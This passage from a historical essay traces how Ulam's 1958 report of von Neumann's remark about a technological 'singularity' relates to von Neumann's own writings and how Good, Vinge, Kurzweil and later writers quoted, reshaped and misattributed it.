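Von Neumann expected other technologies to cause similar trouble, even if they were useful. He thought nuclear energy might be as free as air within a few decades. Machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes were already running for long periods with only a few errors a day or week, and he was sure that people would use them to control factories and plan economies. He also expected people to change the climate deliberately, for example by spreading a thin layer of coloured material on ice fields so that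 they absorbed more sunlight and melted. He thought carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. In his view, climate control would bind nations' affairs together more closely than the threat of nuclear war had done, and it could also be used as a weapon.

Von Neumann thought that by 1980 the crisis would probably have grown far beyond anything seen before. He wrote that "nobody can say" when or how it would end.

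He considered banning dangerous technologies and gave several reasons why it would not work:

- The parts of science and technology depend on one another so closely that only a halt to all progress would be enough.
- Useful and harmful techniques are too close to separate for long. Governments had tried to keep military science apart from the rest, and their secrets lasted perhaps five years.
- Any country that broke a ban could gain a military advantage, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority able to do that could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts.
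- A ban went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and people would accept one only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that fear of its consequences would be enough to end it. That left only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He ended by hoping that humanity would come through, as it had before, and asked for "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

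### Machines that build more complicated machines

The best evidence that von Neumann could have been thinking of machines is his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which asked whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods evolution has made them more complicated. For a machine this seems impossible at first, because a parent that needs both a complete description of its offspring and the equipment to carry it out ought to be more complicated than the offspring.

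Von Neumann showed how a machine could reproduce itself. He imagined a reservoir of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. Machine A can build anything for which it has instructions, and machine B can copy the instructions. A controller, C, makes A build the new machine, makes B copy the instructions, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If A + B + C is given the instructions for building itself, it produces a complete copy of itself, instructions included. This is not circular, because A + B + C exists before anyone writes its description.

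One can also add instructions for another machine, F, so that each copy builds an F as well. A random change in that part of the instructions alters F but does not stop the machine from reproducing. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation that an organism survives. He concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can copy themselves "or even construct higher entities".

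A threshold beyond which complexity can increase on its own resembles the later idea of a technological singularity, but von Neumann did not draw that conclusion in the lecture. He said nothing about how fast the process might go, when anyone might build such machines, or what they would do to human life. Complexity is also not the same as intelligence. In the discussion afterwards, he said that a network designed from a description of everything the nervous system does might be too large to fit into the physical universe.

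Von Neumann did notice how quickly computers were improving. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece from his time on the Atomic Energy Commission, he estimated that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945. Ten doublings make a factor of 1,024, and he called this thousandfold increase astounding. But exponential growth has no singular date. He mentioned the increase only as an example of how complicated weapons work had become.

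### What the conversation was probably about

The sentence is most likely about technology in general. Ulam says they discussed this, and von Neumann's 1955 essay has the same main elements: progress is accelerating, it is reaching some kind of limit, and nobody can foresee the result. However, the essay does not use the word "singularity", and the limit it describes is the size of the earth.

Nuclear war is the next most likely subject. In *The doomsday calculation*, the writer William Poundstone (2019) suggested that the singularity "could be another name for doomsday". Ulam and von Neumann both worked on the hydrogen bomb, von Neumann had expected a calamity soon after 1945, and Ulam used the phrase "history of the race" again on page 39, this time about nuclear energy. But "changes in the mode of human life" is an odd way to describe a war, and if Ulam had meant extinction, he would have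 had little reason to add "as we know them". He and von Neumann may well have talked about nuclear weapons as one danger among several.

There is much less reason to think that Ulam and von Neumann were discussing intelligent machines. The sentence doesn't mention superhuman intelligence. It doesn't mention the theory of automata either, though Ulam admired the theory, praised it later in the same article, and could easily have included it here. Computers may have come up, since both men used them, but von Neumann's 1955 essay suggests that he would have treated them as one technology among many.

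A second account of the conversation might settle the question, but writers who quote it rely on the 1958 article. Ulam came close to the theme in his memoir *Adventures of a Mathematician*, where he marvelled that a few scribbles on a blackboard "could change the course of human affairs", but he was thinking of what von Neumann and other theorists had already done to the world. In *Von Neumann*, a talk at Los Alamos, Ulam (1976) also recalled discussions that he and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had with von Neumann about mathematics and computing, a subject he called the "music of the future".

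Any further evidence is most likely to be in the two men's papers. Von Neumann's are mainly at the Library of Congress. Ulam's are in Philadelphia, and the American Philosophical Society's guide lists his notes and annotated drafts for the memorial article in box 6 of Series IX. Box 3 of Series VIII holds material from 1980 for an unpublished biography of von Neumann, including outlines by Ulam and drafts by Stephen White. The collection also has Ulam's correspondence with von Neumann, and calendars and address books going back to 1934, which might help date their meetings.

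## How later writers quoted and used the sentence

### Before Vinge cited Ulam

The earliest known quotation of the singularity sentence in writing about artificial intelligence is in Vinge's 1993 essay, 35 years after Ulam published it. A mathematician or biographer may well have quoted it sooner, since the *Annals* had reprinted the article in 1982. But *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), which follows the idea from 1847 onwards, mentions no earlier quotation.

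In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published an argument that later writers often set beside Ulam's sentence. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. This would set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Danaylov pointed out that Good never used the word "singularity" for this.

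Vinge used the word "singularity" for about ten years before he cited Ulam. In a 2001 interview, included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote a 900-word piece for *Omni* magazine, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". His comparison in that piece came from black holes, not from complex analysis. He wrote that once people created intelligences greater than their own, the world would pass beyond their understanding. He saw this as already a practical problem for novelists, who had to put a nuclear war in between if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

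Vinge told the interviewer he had looked for precursors when NASA asked him for a talk in 1992 or 1993, and he probably found Ulam's sentence then. The *Annals* reprint came out in the same year as the panel, but nothing suggests he had read it.

### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. These entities might be computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, people with improved brains, or people linked so closely to computers that the combination counted as superhuman.

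Vinge expected progress to become much faster because superhuman minds would take over the work, including making still better minds. He compared this to the human advantage over natural selection, which tests a change by whether animals survive with it. People can imagine the result beforehand and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought superhuman minds would be as great a departure from the human past as people are from other animals. He called the change a singularity because "our old models must be discarded" when it comes.

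He did not think speed alone was enough. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and doubted that a thousand years of this would produce any human insight.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in full, including the opening words about a conversation, and introduced it as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann. He commented that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. In a 2001 interview he added that he and von Neumann had both expected an unknowable future, but for different reasons.

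Vinge correctly distinguished von Neumann's idea from his own but was less careful in attributing the word. He wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", although Ulam may have supplied it.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, later described a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, whether or not anything becomes infinite. This fits the mathematical meaning better than the black hole does. A shock wave is one example, and Vinge had already compared the approach of the Singularity to a shock wave in *What is the Singularity?* (1993), a fuller text of his essay from that year.

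Vinge came closer to von Neumann's views when he argued in the 1993 essay, without quoting him, that governments could not prevent the Singularity even if all of them feared it. Vinge reasoned that any country that gave up an advance in automation would leave its economic and military benefits to somebody else. Von Neumann had made a similar argument against banning dangerous technologies in 1955.

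### Kurzweil's shortened quotation

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a shorter version of the sentence in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He wrote that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" in the 1950s that "the ever-accelerating progress of technology . . . gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. Kurzweil left out the changes in how people live. He also left out that Ulam was describing the topic of a conversation, and instead presented the words as von Neumann's claim about technology.

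In the chapter, Kurzweil called the words "John von Neumann's statement" and the first reference to the Singularity as something that could rupture human history. In his endnote, he more accurately described them as "paraphrased by Stanislaw Ulam". He also shortened Good's argument, which he printed at the head of a section, ending the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make" and omitting the condition that the machine be docile.

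Kurzweil found two observations in the sentence, acceleration and singularity, and explained both by exponential growth. He wrote that such growth is hardly noticeable at first and becomes explosive after the "knee of the curve". But an exponential curve has no fixed knee, because where it appears to bend depends on where the graph ends. If something doubles every year, it reaches half its final height in year nine of a ten-year graph and in year nineteen of a twenty-year graph.

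Kurzweil knew that exponential growth never becomes infinite, and said in the same chapter that mathematically there would be no rupture. In an appendix he considered equations that do reach infinity on a fixed date, including the one in which a quantity grows at a rate equal to its square. He preferred an equation in which knowledge, W, grows at the rate W ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm. One solution, W = e^(e^t), eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential but is finite at every time t. He preferred this equation because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Kurzweil's Singularity is therefore a period of extremely rapid change, with no singular point in the mathematics.

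Kurzweil explained the word "singularity" again in the introduction to his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. He called it a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change. He said he had borrowed it from mathematics and physics, giving division by zero and black holes as examples, and did not mention von Neumann in the explanation.

### How the quotation changed

Ulam did not date the conversation, and later writers gave it different dates. Wikipedia's article *Technological Singularity*, as it stood in 2014, dated von Neumann's words to the mid-1950s. David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, put the idea in the 1940s. Rob Toews dated the quotation to 1958 in *Forbes*, and Robert Smith pointed out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that von Neumann died in 1957.

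Mistakes in the references suggest that some writers did not work from the *Bulletin*. Vinge incorrectly listed Ulam's article as "Tribute to John von Neumann". The same wrong title is in Kurzweil's endnote and in an undated essay by Daniel Miessler, *What the Singularity Actually Means*, so they may have copied it from Vinge or from each other. In her Backreaction post, Hossenfelder cited chapter 16, page 157, of a supposed 1958 biography by Ulam. The page number may come from the 1982 reprint of the article, which begins on page 157.

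A more serious error is a definition, not found in Ulam's article, of the singularity as the moment beyond which "technological progress will become incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Danaylov printed this in 2012 as von Neumann's "alleged" definition, without a source. The closest earlier wording is in the 2005 talk, where Vinge summed up Ulam's sentence as the notion that progress "may become incomprehensibly complex and rapid". Somebody probably turned Vinge's summary into a quotation, though no known text shows this. Orban's account of a 2008 interview with Vinge also credits von Neumann with foreseeing "rapid, unintelligible progress", so Vinge may have described the sentence this way more than once.

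Later accounts dropped Danaylov's word "alleged". *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, published in June 2025 on his own site, Singularity Weblog, presents the definition as von Neumann's. The consultancy Global Advisors (2026) wrote that von Neumann "later described" the singularity in these terms.

The table compares these versions with those by Donoho, Poundstone, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh (in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*), and with the one in a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Technological Singularity* article.

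| Version | Who printed it | What changed | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the ever-accelerating progress of technology . . . gives the appearance" | Kurzweil | Omits the conversation and the changes in human life | A topic of conversation becomes von Neumann's claim, and only about technology |
| "The history of technology ... gives the appearance" | Donoho, quoting from Kurzweil | "History" replaces "ever accelerating progress" | The acceleration disappears, and with it the reason to expect a singularity |
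| "One conversation [with John von Neumann]" | Walsh | Adds a name in brackets | A very likely inference becomes explicit |
| "give the appearance", with the date 1958 | Toews, according to Smith | Omits the conversation and changes "gives" to "give" | Ulam's report becomes a direct quotation from a man who was already dead |
| "human affairs…could not continue" | Poundstone | Omits "as we know them" | The end of a way of life sounds like the end of humanity |
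| "changes in human life" | Wikipedia's *Technological Singularity* | Omits "the mode of", and "ever" before "accelerating" | Slightly vaguer about what is changing |
| "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated" | Danaylov, Global Advisors | Entirely new words | The singularity becomes a limit on human understanding |

Donoho's version does not match the passage in Kurzweil's 2005 book, so either Donoho changed it or Kurzweil worded it differently elsewhere. Walsh's addition does little harm, because the brackets show that Ulam did not write it.

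Poundstone's omission matters more because the words he left out are the main evidence against his doomsday reading. He also called the singularity "the ultimate black swan event", meaning one nobody could predict from anything earlier, which fits the mathematical term well.

### Whether the sentence is the origin of the idea

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Amnon Eden and his co-authors treat the sentence as the coining of the term. Walsh treats it as a precursor and adds that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one.

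The best argument for calling Ulam's sentence the origin of the singularity idea is its date. Ulam published it 25 years before Vinge's piece in *Omni*, and it already combines accelerating technology with a point beyond which life as people know it could not continue. Hossenfelder argued on Backreaction that von Neumann, not Vinge, was the first to use "singularity" for a possible breakdown of predictability in technological development. Vinge had partly agreed in a 2001 interview.

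Vinge seems to have arrived at the word without Ulam's help, and other science-fiction writers learned it from him. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story from the magazine *Analog* in which a character explains Singularity as a future that Vinge had envisioned. Vinge did not cite Ulam until 1993. The dictionary's entry includes his remarks about Ulam, but its earliest example is Vinge's *Omni* piece. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* also credits *Omni* with the first use of the term in its current technological sense.

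The idea that machines might improve themselves or overtake people is also older than Ulam's article. Danaylov quotes two earlier writers who raised it without calling it a singularity. R. Thornton, an editor, wondered in 1847 whether better calculating machines might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects". Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

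Ulam's sentence is the earliest known use of "singularity" for a break in history caused by technology. It contains part of Vinge's later idea, but there is no evidence that Vinge or Good got their ideas from it.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The June 2025 Singularity Weblog article treats the sentence as a warning and says von Neumann was the first to speak of a "looming event horizon in human history". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. The image resembles Vinge's 1983 comparison, but Ulam's sentence contains nothing like it.

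*Halfway to the Singularity* (Letters from Prometheus, 2025) marks 20 years since Kurzweil predicted a singularity by 2045. It summarizes the essence of von Neumann's observation as the idea that the more advanced technology becomes, the faster it can develop further. This is a reasonable explanation of the acceleration, but Ulam did not say what caused the acceleration.

Miessler objects when people tell him that the Singularity must be close because an AI system has just passed some benchmark. He says the idea concerns "the place where measurement gives out". This reading is closer to the mathematical meaning of "essential singularity" than a forecast based on growth rates is.

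Wikipedia's editors have become more cautious about what the sentence proves. In 2014, the article *Technological Singularity* credited von Neumann with coining the term "singularity" in its technological sense. By March 2026, it called him only the first person "known to have discussed" a singularity in technological progress, and attributed the report of the conversation to Ulam.
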